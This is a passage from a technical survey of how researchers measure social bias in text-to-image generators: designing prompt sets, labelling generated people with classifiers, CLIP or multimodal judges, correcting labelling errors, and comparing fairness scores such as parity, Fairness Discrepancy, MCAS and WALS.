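IMPLICIT-Bench has a neutral prompt for each scene, one that adds the stereotypical attribute and one that adds its opposite. Qwen-Image followed 72% of requests for the stereotype and 48% of requests for its opposite. The gap was widest in scenes where all three neutral images had shown the stereotype. In those scenes, the model followed 97% of requests for the stereotype and 54% of requests for the opposite. Of the images that should have shown the opposite, 31% showed the stereotype instead.

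Where none of the neutral images showed the stereotype, both kinds of request succeeded about 38% of the time. This makes it less likely that the opposite attributes are simply harder to draw. Stable Diffusion 3 showed the same pattern. Its gap in success rates grew from zero in scenes without a default to 59 points in scenes with the strongest default. This is still a correlation, because nobody changed the default to see whether the success rates changed with it.

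The explicit prompts also reveal which attributes an image can't show. For nationality, disability, sexual orientation and socioeconomic status, both requests succeeded in at most 12% of cases. So a low rate of stereotypes for the neutral prompts in these categories doesn't show that the model avoids stereotyping.

Dai and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the neutral prompts to make them less stereotypical. The rewrites raised a combined score for low bias and fidelity to the prompt from 27.4 to 36 when the model was told which stereotype to avoid, but lowered it slightly, to 26.6, when it wasn't. General requests for diversity may fail partly because they don't name the stereotype to avoid.

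*BiasIG* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used opposites differently, in a set of 47,040 prompts run on eight open models. Some of the neutral prompts come in pairs, such as "rich" and "poor". A generator that draws too many white people for both defaults to white people, while one that draws too many for "rich" and too few for "poor" associates race with wealth. All eight models leaned towards association, scoring between 62 and 66 on a scale where 50 is the midpoint. This design could help separate the general default to men in Gupta and Brown's images from associations between gender and particular jobs.

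Naming one attribute in a prompt can also shift another. When Luo and colleagues asked SDXL Turbo for a tennis player, 51% of the players were women. The share was 56% when the prompt specified a white player, 40% for a Black player, 35% for an East Asian player and 22% for a South Asian player. Luo and colleagues treat only the 22% share as a severe imbalance, but the drop for East Asian players is also large. The models also failed to draw an East Asian husband with a white wife, though they could draw a white husband with an East Asian wife.

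Prompts that name the gender let researchers compare how a generator depicts men and women in the same job, including their clothes and whether they are working. *Strike a POSE* (2026) does this for 20 occupations and four open generators. But such prompts cannot show which gender the generator would depict if the prompt didn't specify one.

### Stories in several images

Some stereotypes concern what people do, and a single picture may leave that unclear. In *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation*, Park, Min and colleagues (2026) adapted 140 short scenarios, half in English and half in Korean, from a test for language models. Each scenario describes two people and an event without saying who played which part. One, for example, involves a truck driver and an optometrist, one of whom fails to help. The team requested each scenario as a photo, a storyboard and a four-panel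 comic, and recorded whether the result followed the stereotype, reversed it or left it unclear who did what.

Four commercial models, GPT-Image-1.5, GPT-Image-2, Nano Banana 2 and Nano Banana Pro, followed the stereotype in 26% of photos on average. The rate was about 10 percentage points higher for storyboards and 18 for comics. Park and colleagues conclude that narrative formats amplify stereotypes.

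Their own figures support a weaker conclusion, that comics reveal more of a model's choices but those choices are no more one-sided than in photos. In English, Nano Banana 2 followed the stereotype in 17% of photos and 45% of comics, but reversals rose almost as much, from 10% to 36%. Neutral results fell from 72% to 19%, because a comic has to show who did what and a photo doesn't. Across the four models and both languages, stereotypes outnumbered reversals by about two to one in photos and only about 1.2 to one in comics.

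This count also leaves out why a character failed to help. The comics showed the truck driver as confused or incompetent when he didn't help, but when the optometrist didn't help, the reason was a busy schedule.

Korean prompts produced stereotypical results 7 percentage points more often than English ones. Some of the Korean comics also mixed in Japanese or Chinese text or used overly traditional East Asian imagery. Two open models, FLUX.1-dev and SDXL, produced neutral results in 94% of cases, but mainly because they couldn't follow the instructions. Poor comprehension can therefore lead to a good score, as with MAGBIG's unsupported languages.

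### Disability

Studies of disability have to name it in the prompt, because generators rarely show a recognisable disability unprompted. *Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds* (Lichtenberg, Gatt and Masthoff, 2026) therefore compares prompts that differ only in whether they mention a disability, such as "Photo of a person" and "Photo of a disabled person". Its benchmark, INCLUDE-BENCH, has 352 prompts, many of which add a place or an activity. Fifteen open models and two commercial ones, Nano Banana and GPT-Image-1-mini, each generated 20 images per prompt, for a total of 119,680.

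They sorted the images into ten clusters by visual similarity and had a model write captions. Wheelchairs were common in two of the clusters. Based on the published percentages, about 73% of the images for "disabled" fell into these two, not far below the 81% for "mobility impaired". The generators thus depict disability in general almost as if it meant using a wheelchair. About a third of the images for "blind" fell into a cluster where blindfolds were common.

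Adding "disabled" to the prompt also changed the ages of the people shown. Older white women appeared 11 times as often as they did for prompts that mentioned no disability, and young white women about a third as often. A shift toward older people is partly realistic because disability becomes more common with age, but these ratios come from comparing the generator's images with each other, not with real age data.

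Lichtenberg and colleagues left out cognitive and intellectual disabilities because they are less visible. Yet in the US figures they cite, cognitive disabilities are more common than mobility impairments (13.8% of adults versus 12.2%). It is easier for a visual audit to test how a generator depicts a wheelchair user than to test whether it represents disabled people as a whole.

### Prompts found by automated search

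People came up with the prompts in every set described so far. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues, 2026) instead uses Bias-Guided Prompt Search, a method released in December 2025 in which a program looks for neutral prompts that produce a strong skew.

A language model writes a prompt one token at a time, under instructions not to mention gender. At each step, the program keeps several possible beginnings, extends them and partly runs the image generator on each. Linear probes on the generator's internal activations estimate whether the person will be a man or a woman. The program then keeps the candidates with the highest values of

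$$J(a,s)=\log P(s)+\lambda\log\Bigl(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}P(a\mid x_i,s)\Bigr)$$

Here $P(s)$ is the language model's probability for the prompt $s$, and this first term keeps the wording natural. The second term averages the probe's probability for the target attribute $a$, such as "man", over $K$ runs with different noise $x_i$. A larger $\lambda$ gives more weight to the skew and less to natural wording.

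Small changes to a prompt can affect the gender of the people in the images. Adding "with intense focus" to a prompt for a scientist raised the share of men from 65% to 95%. Words such as "screens" and "saxophone" led to images of men, while "library" and "garden" led to images of women. None of these words refers to gender, and a researcher working from a list of occupations would be unlikely to try them.

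In Stable Diffusion 1.5, prompts written by people produced 53% men, while prompts found by searching for ones that produce men gave 91%. In a version of the model that other researchers had fine-tuned to reduce bias, the figures were 49% and 76%. Balance on a familiar set of prompts therefore doesn't guarantee balance on others.

The search aims for extremes, so its results don't show how often users would encounter such a skew. It also doesn't keep every prompt neutral. In the searches for men with the highest $\lambda$, the team removed 17% of the prompts for the original model and 22% for the fine-tuned one because they revealed the gender. Because the probes need access to internal activations, outsiders can't run this version on a closed commercial model.

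### The leading commercial generators

Evidence on the newest commercial systems comes mostly from smaller sets of prompts. *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education* (Entezami, Lan and Endres, 2026) used 25 prompts drawn from university lecture topics to generate 500 images with GPT Image 2 and Imagen 4. In GPT Image 2's pictures of a single person, 125 of 134 people were men, and all nine women appeared in images about user interfaces. In its pictures of groups, 52% of the people were men.

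Entezami and colleagues conclude that both models represent gender more evenly in groups than in images of one person, but the difference is much less clear for Imagen 4. Women were 16% of the people shown alone in its images and 20% of those shown in groups. The share of men fell from 76% to 64%, mainly because the annotators put more people in the "other" category. The group prompts also covered different subjects, such as teamwork and workplace culture, so the number of people may not be the only cause of the difference.

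Dai and colleagues ran their neutral prompts on GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2 and had a vision-language model rate how stereotypical the images were from 0 to 5. GPT Image 2 averaged 3.5 and Nano Banana 2 averaged 3.2, close to Qwen-Image's 3.4. The benchmark keeps only scenes that Qwen-Image tends to stereotype, so the high scores mean that the commercial models share many of Qwen-Image's defaults. Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21% of the requests, mostly on race, religion and profession, and its average excludes them.

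A prompt can also hint at race without naming it. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) uses surnames, cities and occupations, for which US census data give a racial breakdown. Compared with those data, Imagen 4 Fast drew too few Black people for "a person from Baltimore" and too many white people for the occupations.

The broadest recent audit examined how generators depict people whose race and sex are specified in the prompt. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026) combined 14 racial, ethnic and national labels with two sexes and eight occupations, and generated 51,300 faces with 27 systems, including GPT Image 2, Nano Banana Pro and Midjourney v8. None of the prompts mentioned looks, but two programs trained to predict human ratings of attractiveness scored white faces above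 Black and Nigerian ones for all 27 systems.

The programs themselves could favour white faces, so the team also ran them on photographs of real people. In the photographs, the gap between white and Black faces was 0.23 and 0.38 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 and 0.74 in the generated images. The programs' bias could therefore explain part of the gap in the generated images, but probably not all of it. An audit that counted only who appears would have missed this gap, because each prompt specified the person's race and sex.

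Together, these audits cover recent systems from OpenAI, Google and Midjourney, but they report no results for GPT-Image 2.5. The newest OpenAI generator they cover is GPT Image 2. The largest sets, by Girrbach and colleagues and Luo and colleagues, have so far covered only open models. Cost is one obstacle to testing closed models. Friedrich and colleagues estimated that running MAGBIG on DALL-E 3 and Imagen 3 would cost more than $30,000.

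### Assembling a prompt set

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a generator associates caring for others with women. The experience of these audits suggests the following procedure.

1. Write down the belief, the attribute to measure and the reference distribution, including the country it comes from. Use neutral prompts to find out who appears, and prompts that name the gender to find out how the generator depicts them.
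2. Take the subjects from an outside list, such as a labour classification or a time-use survey, so that personal expectations don't determine the selection. Include as many subjects unrelated to care as related to it. If women dominate both halves, the generator has a general default to women.
3. Remove clues from the neutral prompts, such as names, pronouns and adjectives like "gentle". Then show each prompt on its own to people who don't know the purpose of the study, and ask whether it suggests a man or a woman.
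4. Write several versions of each prompt, such as a portrait, a person at work and a description of the work. Report the results for each version as well as the average.
5. Add three controls: "a photo of a person", the same scene with a woman, and the same scene with a man. If the generator can't produce both a woman and a man on request, the neutral result for that scene is hard to interpret.
6. Have native speakers translate the whole set, and repeat the controls in each language.
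7. Run a small pilot. Count refusals, images without people and images of mixed groups, and decide how to treat them. Then fix the prompts and the number of images before the main run.
8. Keep prompts from an automated search, or prompts chosen because they produced a stereotype, in a separate set. Measure them with new seeds, and preferably on a second model, since the images used to select them will overstate the effect.

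## Labelling what the images show

The prompts produce thousands of images, and each needs a label before researchers can count how many show women or turbans. The labels can come from people, face classifiers, CLIP, or a multimodal model that answers questions about a picture. All of them make mistakes, which can be as large as the skew researchers are trying to measure.

### Only appearances to go on

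A generated person, unlike a real person in a photograph, has no identity against which to check a label, so the label records only how the picture looks to an observer. For this reason, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026), who audited 56,000 faces from eight generators in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, described their gender counts as shares of "male-coded" and "female-coded" faces.

Their classifier had only two gender labels. Such a classifier could report an even split both for a generator that draws 50 clearly masculine and 50 clearly feminine faces and for one that draws 100 androgynous faces. Luo and colleagues also used two sexes for BiasIG, because they considered it impossible to infer a non-binary gender reliably from looks. That is a fair reason not to add a "non-binary" label, but an "unclear" label would avoid the problem. When their labelling model returns "unknown", the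 program queries it again and eventually discards the image, so the results exclude the most ambiguous people.

Race labels have a similar problem. Luo and colleagues had no Latino category, and Wei and colleagues merged Indian, Latino and Middle Eastern faces into "Others" because their classifier confused them. Merging makes the labels more reliable, but the audit can no longer detect when a generator draws many Indian people and no Latino people.

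### How far people agree

Human judgment is the usual standard for checking a program, but people also disagree with each other. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, labelled the people in a huge collection of captioned web images, which researchers use to study how training data affect generators. To check their classifier, they had two people label 648 of the images by gender and by seven racial or ethnic groups. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

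$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of images on which two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

On race, kappa was 0.654 between the two people and averaged 0.638 between the classifier and a person, so the classifier did almost as well as a second person. If both raters used the seven groups equally often, they would agree 14% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.654 would mean that they chose the same label about 70% of the time. Most disagreements were over whether the person shown was white, Latino or Middle Eastern, or whether they were East or Southeast Asian. On gender, the classifier and the human raters never confused men with women, though they sometimes disagreed about whether the gender was clear.

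These were mostly photographs, and generated faces can be harder to label. *Evaluating Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024) reports difficulty telling Black men from Black women in the generated images. Wei and colleagues noticed that some generators drew "Indian" people who looked Latino. In a test, 19 raters identified white, Black and Asian faces correctly 89% to 97% of the time but often confused the three groups that the study had merged.

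Dai and colleagues asked a harder question for IMPLICIT-Bench. Twelve people rated how strongly each of 300 images reflected a given stereotype, on a scale from 0 to 5. For more than two raters and an ordered scale, a suitable measure is Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same image, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if the ratings were shuffled among the images. Ratings of 0 and 5 count as a larger disagreement than ratings of 2 and 3. Alpha was 0.65 for gender stereotypes, so disagreement was about a third of what shuffling would produce. For disability, alpha was 0.37, so disagreement was almost two thirds of that level.

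The low figure for disability comes from only nine images, so it is weak evidence about disability in general, but it fits the earlier finding that generators often can't depict a disability recognisably. The team excluded a thirteenth rater for disagreeing with the others, which raises all the figures. Averaging twelve ratings removes much of the random disagreement between people, but not a prejudice that all twelve share.

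Cost limits human labelling to small samples. Dai and colleagues' volunteers rated 300 images, while GPT-5.4 labelled all 16,479 images in the benchmark for about $20.

### Face classifiers

A face classifier finds a face, crops the image to it and predicts attributes such as gender, race and age. Two common choices are FairFace, trained on a data set of photographs balanced by race, and DeepFace, a free software library. Both can process thousands of images cheaply.

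However, they need a visible face. When Wei and colleagues asked for a "fearful person", the program found no face in 29% of the images from Wan2.1 and 21% of those from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, often because the person was covering their face with both hands. The team replaced these images with new ones until it had 1,000 usable faces. If a generator draws women covering their faces more often than men, this procedure undercounts women.

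Classifiers can also be much worse at recognising one gender than the other. In *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026), Doh, Gulati and colleagues generated 26,400 faces with prompts such as "Front photo of a happy Black woman" and checked whether three classifiers returned the gender in the prompt. The table shows the percentage they got right. "Plain" means the prompt had no adjective.

| Classifier | Plain women, SD 2.1 | Plain men, SD 2.1 | "Unhappy" women, SD 2.1 | Plain women, SD 3.5 | Plain men, SD 3.5 |
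|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFace | 51.1 | 99.6 | 11.3 | 76.5 | 100 |
| InsightFace | 80.9 | 87.5 | 28.5 | 83.0 | 89.8 |
| FairFace | 96.8 | 98.9 | 91.3 | 99.8 | 100 |

DeepFace labelled as men almost half of the women that Stable Diffusion 2.1 generated from plain prompts. InsightFace recognised only 1% of the "unhappy" Black women from version 3.5 as women. FairFace recognised nearly all the women from plain prompts and most of the "unhappy" ones, so the images usually contained enough information and the other two classifiers missed it. Part of the error could still come from the generator, since a prompt for a woman doesn't guarantee a recognisable woman.

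Other tests also favour FairFace. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) compared classifiers on small groups of people drawn by FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. FairFace and CLIP matched the race in the prompt for 95% to 96% of faces and the gender for more than 99%. DeepFace matched race for 88% and gender for 93%. In *Text-to-Image Representativity Fairness Evaluation Framework* (2024), DeepFace also had trouble with race in greyscale images and estimated lower ages than human annotators, especially for men.

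Even FairFace is more accurate for some races than for others. In Wei and colleagues' tests on faces showing emotions, it classified only 70% of the happy white faces as white. It rarely confused white and Asian faces, so a shift it measures between those two groups is easier to trust than its figure for the exact share of white people.

### Correcting a known error

If a researcher knows how often a classifier is wrong about each gender, simple algebra can remove the average error. Suppose a classifier labels 20% of the images as women, and tests show that it recognises 90% of women and 95% of men. If the true share of women is $p$, the labelled share consists of the women it recognises and the men it mistakes for women:

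$$0.20=0.90\,p+0.05\,(1-p)$$

Solving for $p$ gives

$$p=\frac{0.20-0.05}{0.90-0.05}\approx 0.176$$

The true share is about 17.6%. In 1,000 images, the classifier would correctly label about 159 of the 176 women and mislabel about 41 of the 824 men as women. It is worse at recognising women than men, but it overstates the number of women because there are many more men to mislabel.

*On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung, 2023) tested this correction on generated images that people had labelled. StyleGAN2, an older generator that draws faces without a prompt, produced 64.2% women by the human count. A classifier that recognised 80% of women and 92% of men put the share at 53.2%, an error of 11 percentage points. For Stable Diffusion, given the prompt "A photo with the face of an individual", the human count was 18.6% women and CLIP's estimate was 20.3%.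 The correction brought the StyleGAN2 estimate to within two points of the human count and the Stable Diffusion estimate to within half a point.

The correction can change an audit's conclusion. Gupta and Brown used DeepFace to label their occupation images and argued that only an implausibly large, one-sided error could explain a 76% share of men. Doh and colleagues measured such an error, and both teams used Stable Diffusion 2.1. DeepFace labelled 23% of Gupta and Brown's images from that version as women. In Doh and colleagues' measurements, it labelled 51.1% of women and 0.4% of men as women. With those rates, the true share of women in Gupta and Brown's images would be $(0.23-0.004)/(0.511-0.004)$, or about 45%, which is close to balance.

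But Gupta and Brown's check suggests that DeepFace did better on their images. At those error rates, it would have mislabelled about 11 in every 50 images from version 2.1. One of the authors reviewed 50 images from all their models and disagreed with DeepFace on only two. With a sample that small, the true error rate could still be as high as about 14%. If all of those errors were women labelled as men, the overall share of men would fall from 76% to about 63%. The images therefore probably do skew towards men, but the size of the skew is uncertain.

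Comparisons between generators are less reliable. DeepFace recognised 51% of the plain women from version 2.1 and 77% of those from version 3.5. A newer model could therefore appear to produce more women only because DeepFace recognises them more often. The error rates have to be measured on images from the same generator and similar prompts.

They also have to be precise. If the classifier in the worked example recognised 98% of men instead of 95%, the corrected share would be 20.5% instead of 17.6%. Estimating a rate near 95% to within two percentage points takes about 450 hand-labelled images of men. The correction also magnifies errors when a classifier is poor, because it divides by a small number. For DeepFace on "unhappy" women, it would turn an error of one percentage point in the labelled share into an error of about ten points.

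With more than two groups, the two error rates become a table of how often the classifier gives each label to members of each group. If $M$ is that table, $p$ the true shares and $q$ the labelled shares, then $q=Mp$, and the researcher solves for $p$. This works badly for groups that the classifier often confuses, because very different true shares then produce almost the same labelled shares.

### CLIP and question-answering models

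Unlike face classifiers, CLIP can label turbans and wheelchairs, because researchers can give it any phrases to choose from. However, it always picks the closest phrase, even when none fits. DeepFace gave no usable race label for 7.5% of the faces in groups generated by FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, while CLIP always returned one of the four races it was given.

CLIP's accuracy varies considerably between tests. Luo and colleagues had ten people label 1,000 generated images and found that CLIP labelled sex correctly in 87% of them, race in 71% and age group in 38%. These figures are far below its results on the groups, but that test used different images and took the prompt as the truth instead of relying on human judgment, so neither test's results apply to a new audit.

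A multimodal model can answer a direct question, such as whether the main person in an image is a man or a woman. It can also tell that person from people in the background, which is why Luo and colleagues chose one, InternVL, over face classifiers. InternVL labelled sex correctly in all 1,000 images, race in 74% and age group in 82%. Further training on FairFace's photographs raised accuracy to 98.6% for race and 95.2% for age group.

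Those figures are higher than the 70% agreement between people on LAION-400M, but Luo and colleagues used four racial categories instead of seven, had annotators cross-check each other's labels, and balanced the images across groups. Their result shows that the model is accurate on fairly clear cases, but not how to label a face on which people disagree.

A question can also include "neither" as an answer, but then the result depends on how readily the labelling model chooses it. Dai and colleagues had two models label the same images, which were generated from neutral prompts. Qwen3-VL answered "neither" for 42% of the images and labelled 52% as stereotypical, while GPT-5.4 answered "neither" for 60% and labelled 37% as stereotypical. The two models gave opposite labels to fewer than 1% of images, so they differed mainly in how much evidence they needed to choose a label other than "neither".

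### When the judge has the same associations

When CLIP both guides the generator and labels its images, an association between software development and men can affect an audit twice. The generator may draw more masculine developers, and CLIP may then label an ambiguous face "a man" because the image also shows a computer and an office. The first effect is a real bias in the images, but the second is a labelling error that would make that bias look larger. Correcting every occupation with the same error rate wouldn't remove this error, because it would be larger for developers than for nurses.

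None of the accuracy tests described so far isolates this effect, but other judges sometimes rely on context. Girrbach and colleagues' classifier assigned a gender based on clothing when most of the person was hidden. Dai and colleagues generated an image of a woman in a home office with hunting trophies on the wall. People rated it 0.42 out of 5 for gender stereotyping, while two multimodal models gave it a 4, apparently because they treated the trophies as masculine.

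A researcher can check CLIP's labels by cropping the images to the face, labelling them again and seeing whether the gap between occupations shrinks. They can also have people label a sample of images from each occupation, then calculate CLIP's error rate for each occupation. Replacing CLIP with another model is a weaker check and is not enough, because that model may have learned the same associations from similar web data.

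An automated judge may also prefer a typical image to a correct one. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (Roy, Bhatia and Eger, 2026) tested this with pairs of images generated from related descriptions. One text described an uneducated person in a room with a single chalkboard. The correct image was meant to show someone who doesn't fit the stereotype, in a room that matched the text. The incorrect image was meant to show someone who does fit it, with a small mistake in the background, such as an extra chalkboard. Other pairs used animals and objects.

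The test counted a failure whenever a judge scored the incorrect image at least as high as the correct one. CLIPScore, which uses CLIP to measure the similarity between image and text, failed on 72% of pairs. VQAScore, which is based on a question-answering model, and GPT-4o each failed on more than 45% of pairs. GPT-5 failed on 24%. Human annotators, who rated a sample of 300 images, always preferred the correct image.

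CLIPScore's result is good evidence that it prefers typical images, because a judge that couldn't count chalkboards but had no such preference would fail about half the time. By the same reasoning, the results for VQAScore and GPT-4o could reflect missed details as much as a preference for typical images. GPT-5's failures were mostly ties. When it failed on animals and objects, the average gap between its two scores was zero.

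The planted mistakes were only in the props, so the study doesn't show that these judges mislabel gender or race. The result matters most for audits that use such a score to discard images that don't match the prompt. If the score favours typical people, the filter will remove more images of other people, and the remaining images will look more stereotypical than the generator's actual output.

### Grouping images without naming identities

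Luccioni and colleagues compared their profession images with clusters of portraits to avoid assigning a gender or race to anyone. A question-answering model turned each portrait into a vector, and a program grouped similar vectors into clusters. The researchers described each cluster by the words in its portraits' prompts, which combined "woman", "man", "non-binary" or "person" with various ethnic terms, or with none.

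In a version with 12 clusters, the largest cluster consisted mostly of images from prompts that said "man" or gave no gender, and "white", "Caucasian" or no ethnicity. This cluster accounted for 47% of the profession images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, 58% from version 2 and 74% from DALL-E 2. Another cluster, mainly of images from prompts for Black and multiracial women, accounted for 3.9%, 4.7% and 0.1%, respectively. These figures show a large difference between the generators without labelling any one person's identity.

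The method needs only a few hundred extra portraits per generator and no hand labels. It also allows one ethnic term to have several appearances. For example, with 48 clusters, the portraits for "Latinx" women fell into groups with different skin tones and hair.

But the clusters depend on how the generators depict the words in the prompts. One cluster came almost entirely from prompts for non-binary people, and 4% to 6% of the profession images fell into it. Those images resemble what the generators produce for the word "non-binary", which may itself be a stereotype, so they don't necessarily show non-binary people.

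Clusters can also reflect a generator's visual style. One of the 12 contained no portraits from DALL-E 2, while 69% of the portraits in another came from that model. Some of the difference between generators may therefore come from lighting or composition rather than the people shown. To find out, a researcher would have to cluster each generator's portraits separately and see whether the difference remains.

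## Turning labels into a score

Suppose a generator draws 100 portraits for "a photo of an engineer", and reliable labels show 84 men and 16 women. For a single prompt, those two counts are enough. A score helps when comparing many occupations or several generators, but every score omits some information, such as the direction of the skew or the differences between occupations.

### Distance from a reference

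*Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision* (2019) introduced Fairness Discrepancy, the Euclidean (straight-line) distance between the shares in the images and the reference shares. If $p_i$ is the share of group $i$ in the images and $\pi_i$ is its reference share, then

$$\mathrm{FD}=\sqrt{\sum_i (p_i-\pi_i)^2}$$

The reference is usually equal shares, or $1/k$ for each of $k$ groups. The engineers' two shares are each 0.34 away from 0.5, so the distance is $\sqrt{0.34^2+0.34^2}\approx0.48$. Perfect balance gives zero. Labelling errors change the distance. For example, the undercount of women that Teo and colleagues found in StyleGAN2's images shrinks it from 0.20 to 0.05.

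The largest possible distance is $\sqrt{1-1/k}$, where $k$ is the number of groups. It is 0.71 for two groups, 0.82 for three and 0.87 for four. *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability* reports average distances for Stable Diffusion of 0.564 for gender (two groups) and 0.558 for race (four groups). These distances are nearly equal, but the gender distance is 80% of its maximum and the race distance is only 64%. *Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (2021) pointed out that the maximum changes with the number of groups and called for a score with a fixed scale.

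Fu, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *FairImagen*, a method that reduces bias by editing the text encoder's output, used a parity score that always runs from 0 to 1. Chen and colleagues adopted it for FAIRFLOW:

$$F=1-\frac{\sum_i\left|p_i-\frac1k\right|}{2\left(1-\frac1k\right)}$$

Half the sum of the gaps is the share of images that would have to change group to make the groups equal. That is 34 of the 100 engineers. The worst case is 50, so the score is $1-34/50=0.32$. A score of 1 means the groups have equal shares, and 0 means only one group appears. With two groups, the score is twice the share of the smaller one.

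The engineers score 0.34 on the parity scale in *DALL-Eval*, where lower is better. A reader who saw 0.32 in one paper and 0.34 in another could easily mistake them for the same measure.

With more than two groups, the distance and the 0-to-1 parity score can also give different rankings of which images are more skewed. One generator might draw 70% white people and 10% each of Black, Asian and Indian people, while another draws 50% white people and 50% Asian people. The first looks worse by distance (0.52 against 0.50), but the second looks worse by parity score (0.33 against 0.40). The rankings differ because the distance squares the gaps, which gives extra weight to one very large group. Neither ranking is wrong, so when a paper reports only one score, the choice of score can determine which generator looks more skewed.

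### One set of images, three references

Both formulas also work with a reference other than equal shares. *Mem2Fair* (2026), a method for text-to-video generators, generalises the parity score by measuring the gaps from any target $\pi$ and replacing $1-1/k$ with $1-\min_i\pi_i$, the largest possible deviation from that target. The table gives the engineers' results for equal shares and for two imaginary workforces. The last row shows the excess of men, which is the OASIS stereotype score for the belief that engineers are men.

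| Score | Equal shares | Workforce 70% male | Workforce 90% male |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance (0 is best) | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Parity score (1 is best) | 0.32 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Excess of men, in points | 34 | 14 | 0 |

Most papers calculate the first two scores only against equal shares, so they would report 0.48 and 0.32 whatever share of the workforce is male. The excess, however, falls from 14 points to zero as that share rises from 70% to 90%.

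The distance and the parity score don't show the direction of the skew, whichever reference is used. Against equal shares, 16 men and 84 women would get the same scores as the original 84 men and 16 women. Against the 90% male workforce, the original images lose a little on both scores because they show too few men, and only the excess distinguishes this from showing too many.

The choice of reference can also make a method for reducing bias look better or worse. *FairGen* (2024) presents one such method and measures the distance from two targets, one with equal shares and one with 20% men and 80% women. The engineers would be 0.48 from the first target and 0.91 from the second.

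### Measuring association instead of counting

Association tests don't require anyone to label each person. They are based on the Implicit Association Test in psychology, in which people sort words and pictures as fast as they can. If people sort faster when "woman" shares a key with "family" than when it shares one with "career", this suggests they associate women more with family. The Word Embedding Association Test replaced reaction times with the cosine similarity between word vectors. *T2IAT* (2023) adapted the idea to generated images. It tests for stereotypes, such as those linking gender to family or career, and for valence, meaning whether a concept is associated with pleasant or unpleasant things.

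Mandal, Leavy and Little (2023), in *Measuring Bias in Multimodal Models*, built a score called MCAS on the word test's formula:

$$s=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(m_i,w)-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\cos(f_j,w)$$

Here $w$ is the CLIP vector for a subject such as an engineer, $m_1$ to $m_n$ are vectors for men and $f_1$ to $f_k$ are vectors for women. A positive result means that the subject's vector is closer to those for men. The subject's vector can come from a generated image or its prompt, and the vectors for men and women can come from generated images or from words such as "he" and "sister". MCAS is the sum of the results for all four combinations.

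The sum is hard to interpret. One of its four parts compares prompts with words, so it would stay the same whatever images the generator produced. The other parts depend on CLIP, which may place an image of an engineer closer to "man" because of the helmet. The sum also can't be converted into a count of people. DALL-E 2 scored +0.08 for CEOs and −0.13 for housekeepers, which gives the direction but not how many of the CEOs were women.

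An unfamiliar scale can easily mislead, as an error in the results shows. Mandal and colleagues report an average of −0.98 for Stable Diffusion on occupations associated with women, but the five individual scores average −0.098. The error carries over into the overall average for female-associated subjects, which is printed as −0.30 but should be about −0.08. They suggest that Stable Diffusion may be more biased than DALL-E 2. But if the signs are ignored, the 28 individual scores average almost the same for both models, 0.068 for Stable Diffusion and 0.069 for DALL-E 2.

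MCAS has only two genders. Mandal, Leavy and Little (2024), in *eXtended Multimodal Composite Association Score (xMCAS)*, added a second axis for the similarity between a subject $x$ and a set of non-binary images and words, $NB$. The result is the MCAS value together with an angle:

$$\tan\theta=\frac{\cos(NB,x)}{1-|\mathrm{mcas}|}$$

The non-binary images and words were closer to the female set than to the male one, so the final formula includes a small offset, 0.0227, to compensate. Both DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion 2 tended to produce feminine features when prompted for a non-binary person. The prompt alone determined which images counted as non-binary, so the new axis measures resemblance to what the generators produce for such prompts, much like the non-binary cluster in *Stable Bias*.

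xMCAS also has a single-number form, the distance from an "unbiased" point. The two axes form a triangle with corners for male, female and non-binary, and the unbiased point is its centre. There the gender score is zero and the similarity to the non-binary set is one third, which gives an angle of 18.43°. The one third comes from the shape of the diagram, and nothing about real engineers or about CLIP suggests that a fair image should have that similarity.

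The published distances don't fit this geometry either. For DALL-E 2, CEOs and beauticians have the same angle (0.46) and gender scores of similar size (0.08 and −0.10), so they should be almost equally far from the centre. The published distances are 0.50 and 0.65. Mandal and colleagues conclude from such distances that bias is about 18% higher for female-dominated subjects than for male-dominated ones, which is doubtful until someone explains the mismatch. The two-part form, which keeps the gender score and the angle separate, is safer.

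### Balanced but repetitive

A generator could draw the same man and the same woman over and over and still get a perfect parity score. Dehdashtian and colleagues designed the Weighted Alignment Score, or WALS, with this problem in mind. A singular value decomposition of the images' CLIP vectors finds the main directions $u_i$ in which they are spread, each with a strength $\sigma_i$. The direction of an attribute, $\delta A$, is CLIP's vector for a description such as "a person with a beard" minus its vector for "a person without a beard". The score measures how well the two match:

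$$\mathrm{WALS}(A)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i\,\delta A^{T}u_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sigma_j}$$

A high value is supposed to mean that the images vary a lot in that attribute, but the formula needs two corrections to measure this. It should use the absolute values of the products, because software may return any $u_i$ with its sign reversed, which would change the total. The average image vector also has to be subtracted first, because otherwise the strongest direction will mostly describe what all the images have in common.

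Even then, WALS doesn't detect the lack of variety when the same man and woman are repeated, because it measures the share of the variety that concerns one attribute, not the total amount. Their images differ only in the direction from the man to the woman, which lies close to the attribute "man", so the score for that attribute would be high. Adding people of different ages, with different hair and backgrounds, would lower the score, because the denominator includes every direction.

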